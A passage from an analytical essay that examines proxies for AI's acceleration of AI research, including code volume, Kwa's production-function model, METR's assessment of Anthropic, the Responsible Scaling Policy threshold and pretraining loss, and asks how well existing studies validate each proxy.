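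Growth in easy work alone can lower the share. If developers make 100 changes a month and revert four, the rate is 4%. If they then use AI to add 100 trivial changes and revert one of those, the rate drops to 2.5%, even though the original kind of work still goes wrong as often. At the firm, the number of reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests.

Teams also repair many faults without reverting anything. Bug fixes rose by a factor of 2.6, which would take them from about 14% of a developer's pull requests to about 20%. He and colleagues had no access to the firm's list of known bugs, so they can't tell whether developers were clearing old faults or repairing new ones. They did find that developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after merging AI-written code than in the week after merging other code. But developers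 were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so the difference mostly reflects more work overall.

Somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can revert it, and human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. The study does not cover faults that show up only when someone tries to extend the code a year later.

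The biggest gap in reverts as a measure of uplift is that they capture harmful changes but not useless ones. A dashboard that works perfectly but that nobody opens will never need reverting, yet it costs money to make. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the firm's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

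These studies suggest caution in inferring value from the amount of code, but Kwa argued in July 2026 that a big enough rise in code still implies a large researcher uplift. He started from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per person, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", and asked how large the overstatement could be.

He treats a researcher's output Y as a combination of code C and everything else O, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

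Y = C^β × O^(1−β)

The exponent β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. The formula is a Cobb-Douglas production function, and with β at one half it gives the square-root rule from the opening example. If AI multiplies code by 8 and doesn't help with anything else, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

The rule builds in an assumption about how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. To test this assumption, Kwa used a more general function in which the elasticity σ can take any value:

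Y = [βC^ρ + (1 − β)O^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Cobb-Douglas is the case in which σ is 1. Let g be how many times faster AI makes coding, M the observed rise in code, and U the researcher uplift. If researchers divide their time so as to get the most done, then

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

Nobody outside Anthropic knows g, but M is 8, so each value of σ determines g and U. If σ = 2 and β = ½, the first equation becomes U = (g + 1)/2 and the second becomes g²/U = 8. Then g² = 4(g + 1), so g is 4.8 and U is 2.91. Kwa's results for other values are very similar.

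| Elasticity (σ) | Speedup on coding (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code can't replace other work, researchers with faster tools move their hours out of coding and into whatever is holding them up. To produce eight times the code, they would then need AI to make coding enormously faster. If code replaces other work easily, they put nearly all their hours into coding, and a fivefold speedup is enough. The overall uplift is about the same in both cases, because the larger speedup applies to a smaller part of the day.

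The match is partly luck. Near σ = 1, the logarithm of U changes with σ at a rate of

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M],

which is zero when ln M is 2, or when M is about 7.4. Anthropic's eightfold rise happened to fall right beside the point at which the elasticity stops mattering.

The share of time spent coding matters much more. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable, and he says he is quite unsure of it. Under the Cobb-Douglas rule, a share of 70% would raise the uplift to 4.3, and one third would lower it to 2. AI surely also helps somewhat with the rest of the job. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, the central estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

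### Whether a new line is worth an old one

All of this assumes that a line merged in 2026 does as much as a line merged in 2024. Kwa gives three reasons why it might not.

The first is verbosity. If AI inflates code at Anthropic by a factor of 1.83, the trial's central estimate, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the Cobb-Douglas uplift is 2.1. A more detailed version of the model, in which AI speeds up important code less than minor code, gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa doubts that verbosity explains most of the rise, because most of it came after AI was already writing the majority of the code, and the newer models don't seem much more verbose.

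People also write code that is barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Like the forty-hour job described earlier, such work still has a minimum value if people choose their tasks sensibly.

The third reason is that researchers may not spend their time sensibly. The formulas treat the time researchers spend coding as a sign of the code's value. If researchers code more because it has become fun, the formulas will overstate how much the code contributes to research.

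Kwa thinks these effects would have to be very large to bring the uplift below 2, and his colleague Nate Rush thinks they could be that large. Rush agrees that an individual researcher could plausibly have an uplift of 2, but objects to inferring so much from one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the 8-fold increase is really only about 2.7-fold (8/3), and taking the square root gives an uplift of 1.6.

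Rush also questions which group of people the average covers. The eightfold figure is total code divided by the number of contributors, so a few people who run many agents could produce most of the rise. If ten researchers used to write equal amounts, and nine carry on as before while one writes 71 times as much, the average rises to (9 + 71)/10 = 8 times its old level. Taking the square root for each person gives an uplift of 8.4 for one and 1 for the rest, an average of 1.7. Kwa takes the square root of the average instead, which gives 2.8.

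The GitHub data support Rush's view. Developers working alongside agents produced 8.4 times as many lines of code, almost the same rise as at Anthropic, and Kwa's rule would convert that to an uplift of 2.9. But they made only 1.65 times as many pull requests and 1.2 times as many releases. The comparison with AI research is rough, because many of these developers were hobbyists, and AI researchers rarely write code to release it. Still, the data show that lines of code can rise eightfold while pull requests and releases rise much less.

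The two analyses also disagree about elasticity. Kwa argues that σ must be at least 0.5 at Anthropic, because a lower value would require an absurd speedup. At 0.25, the value that Demirer and colleagues estimated, coding would have to be about 270 times as fast and take up 1.5% of the working day under his equations. The two elasticities don't measure quite the same thing, so both could be right. But Kwa's lower limit also depends on the eightfold rise being real. With Rush's 2.7-fold rise, an elasticity of 0.25 requires only a sevenfold speedup, which is believable, and gives an uplift of 1.9.

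### Forty-five times the code

Anthropic has since published a much larger figure. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, cites the company's amended filing for its stock market listing and reports that engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa's article predates this figure, but his equations can be applied to it. The results below are only an illustration, not an estimate of Anthropic's uplift, and again assume that coding used to take half of the time.

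| Elasticity (σ) | Speedup on coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift at 45x | Uplift at 8x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 550 | 4% | 3.7 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 45 | 50% | 6.7 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 23 | 96% | 12.2 | 2.91 |

At eight times the code, the highest uplift in the table is 6% above the lowest. At 45 times, it is more than three times the lowest. The logarithm of M is then 3.8, far from 2, the value near which σ has little effect on uplift, and ln U changes with σ about forty times as fast as it does at eight times the code. A forecaster therefore can't ignore the elasticity at 45 times the code, and nobody has measured it for AI research.

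Anthropic could narrow the range by finding out how its researchers spend their time. If they now spend 25% to 75% of it on coding, the same equations give an uplift of 5.3 to 8.6. Kwa recommended collecting this information even for the eightfold figure.

His main claim, that the uplift is above 2, holds at all three elasticities. Under the Cobb-Douglas rule, it would fail only if the count overstated real code by a factor of more than 11, whereas a factor of 2 was enough before. But overstatement probably grows with output. As Kwa points out, researchers who produce code fast enough no longer have time to read it, and code that nobody reads can become bloated.

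The eightfold and 45-fold figures may not be comparable. Anthropic gives the baseline for the eightfold figure as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another, and Kwa gives it as 2021–2024. This probably makes little difference, because output per person was flat until 2025. The denominators may matter more. The eightfold figure is merged code per contributor, where a contributor is anyone who had written code for the company in the past twelve months, while the figure in the filing is code contributed per engineer. If the two were comparable, output per person would have risen 5.6-fold in one quarter, after rising 2.3-fold and 1.4-fold in the two quarters before. Anthropic's engineers may have sped up that abruptly, but a change in what the company counted could also explain the jump.

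## Proxies and measured progress inside AI laboratories

Even a 45-fold rise in code matters to a forecast of AI research only if it makes the company's models improve faster. In autumn 2026, METR tried to measure that improvement directly, using Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the models were improving roughly twice as fast as before, far less of a speedup than counts of code or the staff's own reports would suggest. That estimate is also much harder for anyone else to check.

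### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had access to Anthropic's employees and data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to try those models itself, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests. It did not pay METR, but it supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

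Anthropic could also redact anything that was not already public. METR was free to share its broad conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might hold research back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that its full case is stronger than the one it could publish. That may be right, but METR also states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it may not all support the same conclusion.

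Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. Bot Mutiny also reports that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

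### The slope of a benchmark index

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, as Brinsa reports, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of posts on LessWrong, gives the recent trend on METR's graph as about 29 points a year, so the earlier trend must have been about 15 points a year.

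The interval reflects only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how benchmark task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

That assumption can determine whether the same scores show progress slowing down or speeding up. Suppose three models, each a year apart, solve 50, 80 and 95 of a benchmark's 100 tasks. If the tasks are evenly spaced in difficulty, progress has slowed by half, from 30 tasks a year to 15. Suppose instead that the last tasks are much harder, and each equal step in ability halves the number still unsolved. Going from 50 unsolved tasks to 20 then takes 1.3 steps, and going from 20 to 5 takes 2, so progress has sped up by about 50%. This problem grows as benchmarks saturate, meaning that models solve nearly all the tasks, and METR notes that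 Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

The result also depends on which models go into the fit. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR, either that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, part of the acceleration is an artefact.

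Leaving out unreleased models makes it harder to tell an acceleration from a single jump. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could suggest that scores jumped with Claude Mythos and then kept rising at the old rate. The internal models make that explanation hard to maintain. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data quite well. A forecaster who attributes the whole change to a steeper slope may expect too much progress next year, because a jump raises capability only once.

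METR dated unreleased models by when most employees could use them, which is sensible because that is when the models could start to help with research. Public release dates can hide an acceleration. For example, a company might finish two models six months apart, the second scoring 15 points higher, and release the first one month after finishing it and the second four months after. The internal dates imply progress of 30 points a year, and the public dates imply only 20.

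Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They based this judgement on the redacted evidence as well as the index result. Mowshowitz points to precedents in documents that accompanied earlier Claude models, which gave estimates of at least 1.5 and then about 1.7.

### Tasks that need judgement

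METR's conclusion is about well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a gradable result. AP (2026) left out that qualification when it summarised the finding as Anthropic "developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly", which sounds like a statement about the company's whole research effort. The index is a proxy for that effort too. A model may become much better at running an experiment that someone has described to it without getting better at deciding which experiment is worth running.

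METR has tried to test the less well-defined kind of work. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had ten business days of access and Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks. Its own few tests included a set of conceptual arguments and Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. Someone then has to judge the quality of that report. METR also ran a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, which produces a time that anyone can compare.

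Measuring progress on such tasks therefore takes a lot of grading. Suppose a new model's reports are truly 5 points better out of 100, and variation among reports and graders gives each model's marks a standard deviation of 10 points. It would take about 32 graded reports from each model for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error. A coding benchmark with automatic tests can deliver thousands of results with less effort, so composite indexes will tend to contain more benchmarks of that kind.

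Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present METR's November evidence on public models and conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. This leaves a gap in the evidence needed to forecast full automation. If judgement is improving more slowly than coding, an index of mostly gradable tasks will make researchers look closer to being replaceable than they are. Judgement could also be improving just as fast as coding without the available tests showing it.

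### Faster than before, or faster than without AI?

Research acceleration compares Anthropic's current pace with the pace it would have now without AI, which nobody has observed. A doubling of the pace since 2025 is therefore not the same as a research acceleration of 2.

METR subjectively estimates that AI explains about 80% of the current increase in the pace of progress. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of that increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so the research acceleration is 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If AI explained only half of the increase, the acceleration would be about 1.3.

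The true figure could also be above 2. New ideas tend to get harder to find, so without AI the pace might have fallen below 1. If it had fallen to 0.8, the research acceleration would be 2.5, even though the pace only doubled from the earlier trend. Anthropic's staff already credited Claude with a substantial gain in the summer of 2025, so the baseline also includes part of AI's contribution.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Other evidence on the causes is more mixed. Brinsa reports that one researcher said colleagues try far more ideas now that an experiment no longer takes a day or two to implement, while another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

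METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has been roughly constant since then, as a single new slope implies, those factors must have faded while AI's contribution grew to replace them. That is possible, because a burst of hiring or one good idea can give a temporary boost, but it is a rather specific scenario. According to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing it, so the 80% is the figure in the assessment that outsiders are least able to check.

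### Twelve times as fast at work

Staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls on the company's Slack, where they used emoji reactions to say how much faster the most capable internal model made them at their own work. The October average was about 12x, compared with a median of about 4x for research output in the March poll. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. An average of 12x could mean that half of the voters said 4x and half said 20x, and people who feel that a tool has greatly changed their work are probably more likely to vote.

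But even accurate answers of 12 could be compatible with a doubling of progress. The first reason is that AI doesn't speed up everything. If it makes 80% of the old workload twelve times as fast and leaves the meetings and decisions in the other 20% unchanged, the uplift on the whole workload is 1/(0.2 + 0.8/12), or 3.75. The same arithmetic applies to AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system that searches for better algorithms. METR quotes the company's announcement that AlphaEvolve made one important piece of Gemini's code 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%. That piece must have taken up only about 5% of the training time.

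Researchers also have to wait for computing power, so a person who can set up twelve experiments in the time one used to take may still have to queue to run them. The table uses the assumption of Cotra's described earlier, that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so algorithms improve with the square root of labour. She estimates that algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress, which implies that algorithmic improvements supply between half and two-thirds of normal growth in capabilities. The rest comes from training compute, which is assumed to grow at its old rate.

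| Share of old work that AI makes 12 times as fast | Labour uplift | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| 80% | 3.75 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The table leaves out diminishing returns, which lower the overall pace further. Researchers presumably used to skip the experiments they thought least likely to work, so running those as well won't bring proportionally more findings. Cotra raised her estimate of the labour uplift to about 10 because of diminishing returns, and she finds that this lines up "surprisingly well" with the polls.

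I wouldn't count the match as much support for either number, because almost any poll result between 2 and 25 would have matched something in METR's range. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3 or 3. Working backwards under the same assumptions, without diminishing returns, a pace of 1.3 implies a labour uplift of 2 to 2.6, and a pace of 3 implies an uplift of 16 to 25.

### A threshold of two

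The difference between "almost twice" and "twice" matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, has a threshold at twice. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the company meets the threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the doubling is plausibly attributable to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

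Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, placed the company below this threshold because AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic was less confident than before that it was below the threshold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company also saw signs that its models' ability to do research on their own was accelerating.

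METR read a private version of the report that was more equivocal. By Brinsa's account, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems fair, because no method described so far can distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the public wording gave a clear "no" when the estimate was very close to 2.

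In its review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had similarly accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February risk report but not the evidence for it, which relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. METR also objected that the February argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

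Whether Anthropic has crossed the policy's threshold depends partly on the baseline. METR compared the present with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic, but the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate. If that rate was 18 points a year on the index instead of 15, a pace of 29 would be only 1.6 times as fast. On the other hand, the policy requires only that the doubling be plausibly due to AI. A doubling that was 80% due to AI would probably qualify, although the research acceleration would be about 1.7.

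Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, thinks it shows that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That same week, Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details that could help other labs go faster.

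### Counting public discoveries

Publicly recorded discoveries avoid the problem of redaction. METR used AI agents to collect dozens of data series, most running to summer 2026, and looked for changes in slope around January of that year. METR warns that the data probably still contain mistakes. The sharpest rise was in software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker might exploit.

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Annual pace compared with 2025 | Share of 2026 reports marked as AI finds |
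|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3x | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11x | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8x | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5x | 1.3% |

These counts depend on how hard people look as well as on how good their tools are. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing flaws with one of its models. The AI labels are also unreliable, since someone who finds a flaw may not mention using AI, and most of the labelled cURL reports name only an employer that works on AI security.

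Flaws also differ in importance, and across the data the more severe categories generally grew less. For cURL, reports above the lowest severity rose from 2 to 14, but 12 of the 15 reports marked as AI finds were in the lowest category. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, found that all reported vulnerabilities rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while those that attackers were known to have exploited rose by 10%. This gap resembles the one between lines of code and releases, though it may narrow because attacks often come months or years after a disclosure.

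METR found a likely acceleration in mathematics, though it considered the evidence weak. It counted three problems from well-known lists that people had solved with AI in 2026, but left out the Riemann hypothesis, which is on several of those lists and which Claude proved in November. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for checking proofs by computer, certified that proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A few famous problems make a poor time series, and paper counts are no better. Monthly submissions in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, but nobody knows how many of the additional papers were worth reading.

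METR found no clear acceleration in optimization, the result most relevant to AI research. The group examined seven series, including chess software, data compression and the time needed to train small models. Stockfish, a chess program, has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013 with no sign of speeding up, and its developers credit a language model with only one change, which made it 0.6% faster. An AI system cut the record for training an image classifier by 23%, but earlier records had fallen by similar amounts. AI's five contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun accounted for a fairly small share of the total progress.

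METR finds this somewhat puzzling. If AI has made Anthropic's algorithms improve two or three times as fast, one might expect similar public competitions to speed up too. They might not, because AI companies keep their best methods secret, Anthropic has deliberately limited how much its public Fable 5 model helps with developing frontier language models, and volunteers have far less computing power than a laboratory. The flat series are therefore weak evidence against an acceleration inside Anthropic, but they count against assuming that AI speeds up every kind of research that has a clear score.

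### Pretraining loss

Companies can also track pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text during pretraining, the stage before training for particular tasks. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity expresses the same measure as a number of equally likely options, which would be 2 for this model.

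Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss and argued that developers should use this measure to compare their models. Loss has a clear advantage over benchmarks because it doesn't hit a ceiling when models answer everything correctly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

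The figure of seven does not measure research acceleration, since nobody has established how much useful capability a given drop in loss brings. A drop can also come from more computing power or more code in the training data. The timing of the break may have little to do with AI assistance. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), another LessWrong commenter, objects that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a model from around March 2026 then delivered the gains from two years of research at once.

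Such a backlog can produce a dramatic break on its own. Suppose a company's research would lower loss by 0.05 every year, but technical problems let only 0.02 a year reach its models. After two years it has 0.06 in reserve. If it solves the problems and uses everything in the third year, loss falls by 0.11, more than five times the previous rate, although the research never sped up. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation. More data points would help show whether research really accelerated, since the faster progress could then continue rather than end once the backlog was used up.

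Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and stressed that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Models with similar loss can therefore differ greatly in capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If the two scales are comparable, that 22-point gap would be about nine months of progress at Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year.

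The measures can disagree in the other direction too. OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in 2026, but two capability indexes, Epoch's and MCI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output. A model that gains a lot from writing long reasoning can score well on a benchmark despite a mediocre loss, and one with an excellent loss may not yet make full use of it.

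Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based partly on loss, and to cross each one only when they can monitor their models well enough. Lorica relays Anthropic's concern that companies would respond to such limits by pushing harder on reinforcement learning or using the wait to find better training methods. A company could then keep its loss just above the limit while its models kept improving.

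## How far the existing studies validate each proxy

Testing a proxy requires studies that measure both the proxy and something closer to the value of the work. Few such studies exist, since most studies of AI uplift measure only one quantity.

The table below lists the main pairs of proxy and outcome, including some from two recent papers. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed developers on GitHub as they moved between Claude models, with the model's benchmark score as the proxy and merged pull requests as the outcome. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) collected trials that recorded both time and quality, including some with consultants and physicians. Speed is the proxy in those trials, because people who finish sooner may also make more mistakes. An "x" marks a multiplier, so 1x means no change.

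| Study | Effect on the proxy | Effect on the nearer outcome | Same direction? | Randomized? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, code | Lines per forecast hour 1.47x | Speed 0.84x | No | Yes |
| Becker and colleagues, self-report | Remembered speed 1.25x | Speed 0.84x | No | Yes |
| Demirer and colleagues, autocomplete | Lines 3.3x | Releases 1.10x | Yes | No |
| Demirer and colleagues, agents working alongside developers | Lines 8.4x | Releases 1.20x | Yes | No |
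| Demirer and colleagues, Codex users | Commits 1.9x | Releases 1.00x | Unclear | No |
| He and colleagues, code | Lines 2.2x | Pull requests 1.8x | Yes | No |
| He and colleagues, usage | Spending on Claude Code 20x | Pull requests 1.7x | Yes | No |
| METR, survey | Reported speed 3x | Reported value 1.4x to 2x | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, code | Merged code 8x | Pace of progress well short of 2x | Yes | No |
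| Anthropic, staff poll | Reported output 4x | Pace of progress well short of 2x | Yes | No |
| Hua, model upgrades | Benchmark score up 5 to 18 points | Merged pull requests per week 1.02x | Unclear | No |
| *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* | Speed 2.3x | Success rate up 7 points (could be chance) | Yes | Yes |
| Lijo, writing tasks | Speed 1.7x | Grades up 18% | Yes | Yes |
| Lijo, consultants on a task that suited AI | Speed 1.3x | Quality up 30% to 34% | Yes | Yes |
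| Lijo, consultants on a task that did not | Speed 1.4x | Correct answers down 24.5 points | No | Yes |
| Lijo, physicians | 119 seconds slower per case | Reasoning scores up 6.5% | No | Yes |

### Agreement in direction but not in size

The proxy and the outcome moved in the same direction in ten of the sixteen rows, but all four clear disagreements come from randomized trials. Selection may partly explain why the non-randomized rows show no clear disagreements, because developers who adopt a tool at the start of a busy period would have made more commits and published more releases anyway. The randomized rows aren't a fair sample either, since researchers chose the consultants' second task for the model's poor performance on it.

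Two of the four disagreements come from METR's early 2025 trial, and the evidence for the one involving lines of code is weaker than it looks. Kwa's central estimate for added lines was 1.83x, with an interval that excluded 1. But Becker and colleagues divided lines by the hours developers had forecast for each task and found a rise of 47% with a p-value of 0.16, which implies an interval of roughly 0.86x to 2.5x. The slowdown is also uncertain. Lijo recalculated its interval with a method suited to a sample of only 16 developers and got −0.2% to +41.6%, which just includes zero. Chance could therefore explain either the rise in lines of code or the slowdown.

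The disagreement with self-reports is much better established, because the 20% time saving that developers remembered lies far outside both versions of the interval. Usage would also have been a misleading proxy, since 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial ended.

The same trial shows that a proxy can pass the individual-level test and still fail the test that matters, which is whether it captures AI's effect. Developers' forecasts of how long a task would take correlated with the actual time at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't, but the developers got the direction of AI's effect wrong.

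The effects agree less in size than in direction. The relative effect used earlier for cancer drugs, a ratio of logarithms, puts the rows on one scale. For lines of code it is 0.08 or 0.09 in the two GitHub rows, 0.70 at the customer-support firm and −0.45 in METR's trial. For an eightfold rise in code, these ratios would predict outcomes of 1.2x, 4.3x and 0.4x. Some of that spread arises because the rows measure different outcomes (releases, pull requests and speed). None of them measures the effect on research, which is what a forecaster wants.

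Companies have the same difficulty with their own figures. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes an organisation whose AI-generated code was projected to rise from about four million lines a year to fifteen million a month. That is a 45-fold increase, the same as in Anthropic's filing. A practitioner at the organisation could not put a monetary value on the code.

The rows that use speed as the proxy also give reason for caution about METR's trials, which treated speed as the outcome. On the task that didn't suit AI, consultants without the model took 38 minutes and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with the model and some training in prompting took 26 minutes, but only 60% got it right. Lijo calculates that using AI saved time overall on that task only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes. The physicians took longer with AI but did better,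 so measuring only speed would have missed a benefit.

The table has no row for transcript estimates because METR compared its time savings factors only with people's guesses. A partial test would take little effort. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers did 110 tasks without AI and logged their hours. A model could estimate from the finished code how long each task took, and researchers could compare its estimates with the logs. This would test the model's estimates on ordinary tasks, but not on the sprawling jobs that people now give to agents.

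There is slight evidence that people's self-reports can at least rank tasks by how much time AI saves. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a time saving of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, against 6% overall. However, METR's intervals for these data are more than twenty points wide, so the six-point difference could easily be chance.

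### Too few trials to test a surrogate

Trial-level surrogacy requires many studies, because each one contributes a single point to the correlation between effects on the proxy and effects on the outcome. Lines of code have the most rows in the table, but there are only five of them. Suppose that five studies showed a correlation of 0.8. The usual interval comes from transforming the correlation r:

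z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3).

Here z is 1.10 and, with n = 5, its standard error is 0.71. The 95% interval for z runs from −0.29 to 2.48, which corresponds to correlations of −0.28 to 0.99. A high correlation across five studies is therefore compatible with a nearly perfect surrogate and with one that is weakly negatively correlated with the outcome. With ten studies the interval would be 0.34 to 0.95, and with twenty it would be 0.55 to 0.92.

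Even twenty trials would not satisfy the German rule, which requires the whole confidence interval to be at or above 0.85. Meeting that rule would take 15 trials if the observed correlation were 0.95 and 86 if it were 0.9. These figures also assume that each study measured its two effects without error.

The five rows also differ too much to be treated as samples from one population. They cover autocomplete and agents, hobbyists and Anthropic's researchers, and four different outcomes. The wider literature is just as mixed. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* counts 187 markers of productivity, and a typical study uses about five. Even task completion time appears in seconds, in percentages and as a score on an agreement scale, so the reviewers could compare the direction of effects but judged it infeasible to pool their sizes statistically.

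One way to get more comparable points is to treat each model release as a trial, as Hua did by comparing the same developers' pull requests in the weeks before and after they switched to a new model. Across six upgrades with known benchmark scores, no change in the share of pull requests merged within a week was distinguishable from zero. Hua also used a 19-day period in June 2026 when a US export directive cut off all customers' access to Claude Fable 5. The merge rate was 1.4 points higher with access to Fable 5, with an interval of −1.4 to +4.3.

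This doesn't show that benchmarks are a bad surrogate. Developers who switched models were already getting 94.5% of their pull requests merged within a week, so the rate could hardly rise, which left little change for any proxy to predict. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension period, the developer who wrote the pull request also merged it in 95% of cases, usually without anyone else's approval. The weekly count of merged pull requests had more room to rise, but its interval of −4.9% to +10.2% doesn't rule out a useful gain. A validation study needs an outcome that can vary and that somebody other than the developer judges.

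### Making each team a trial

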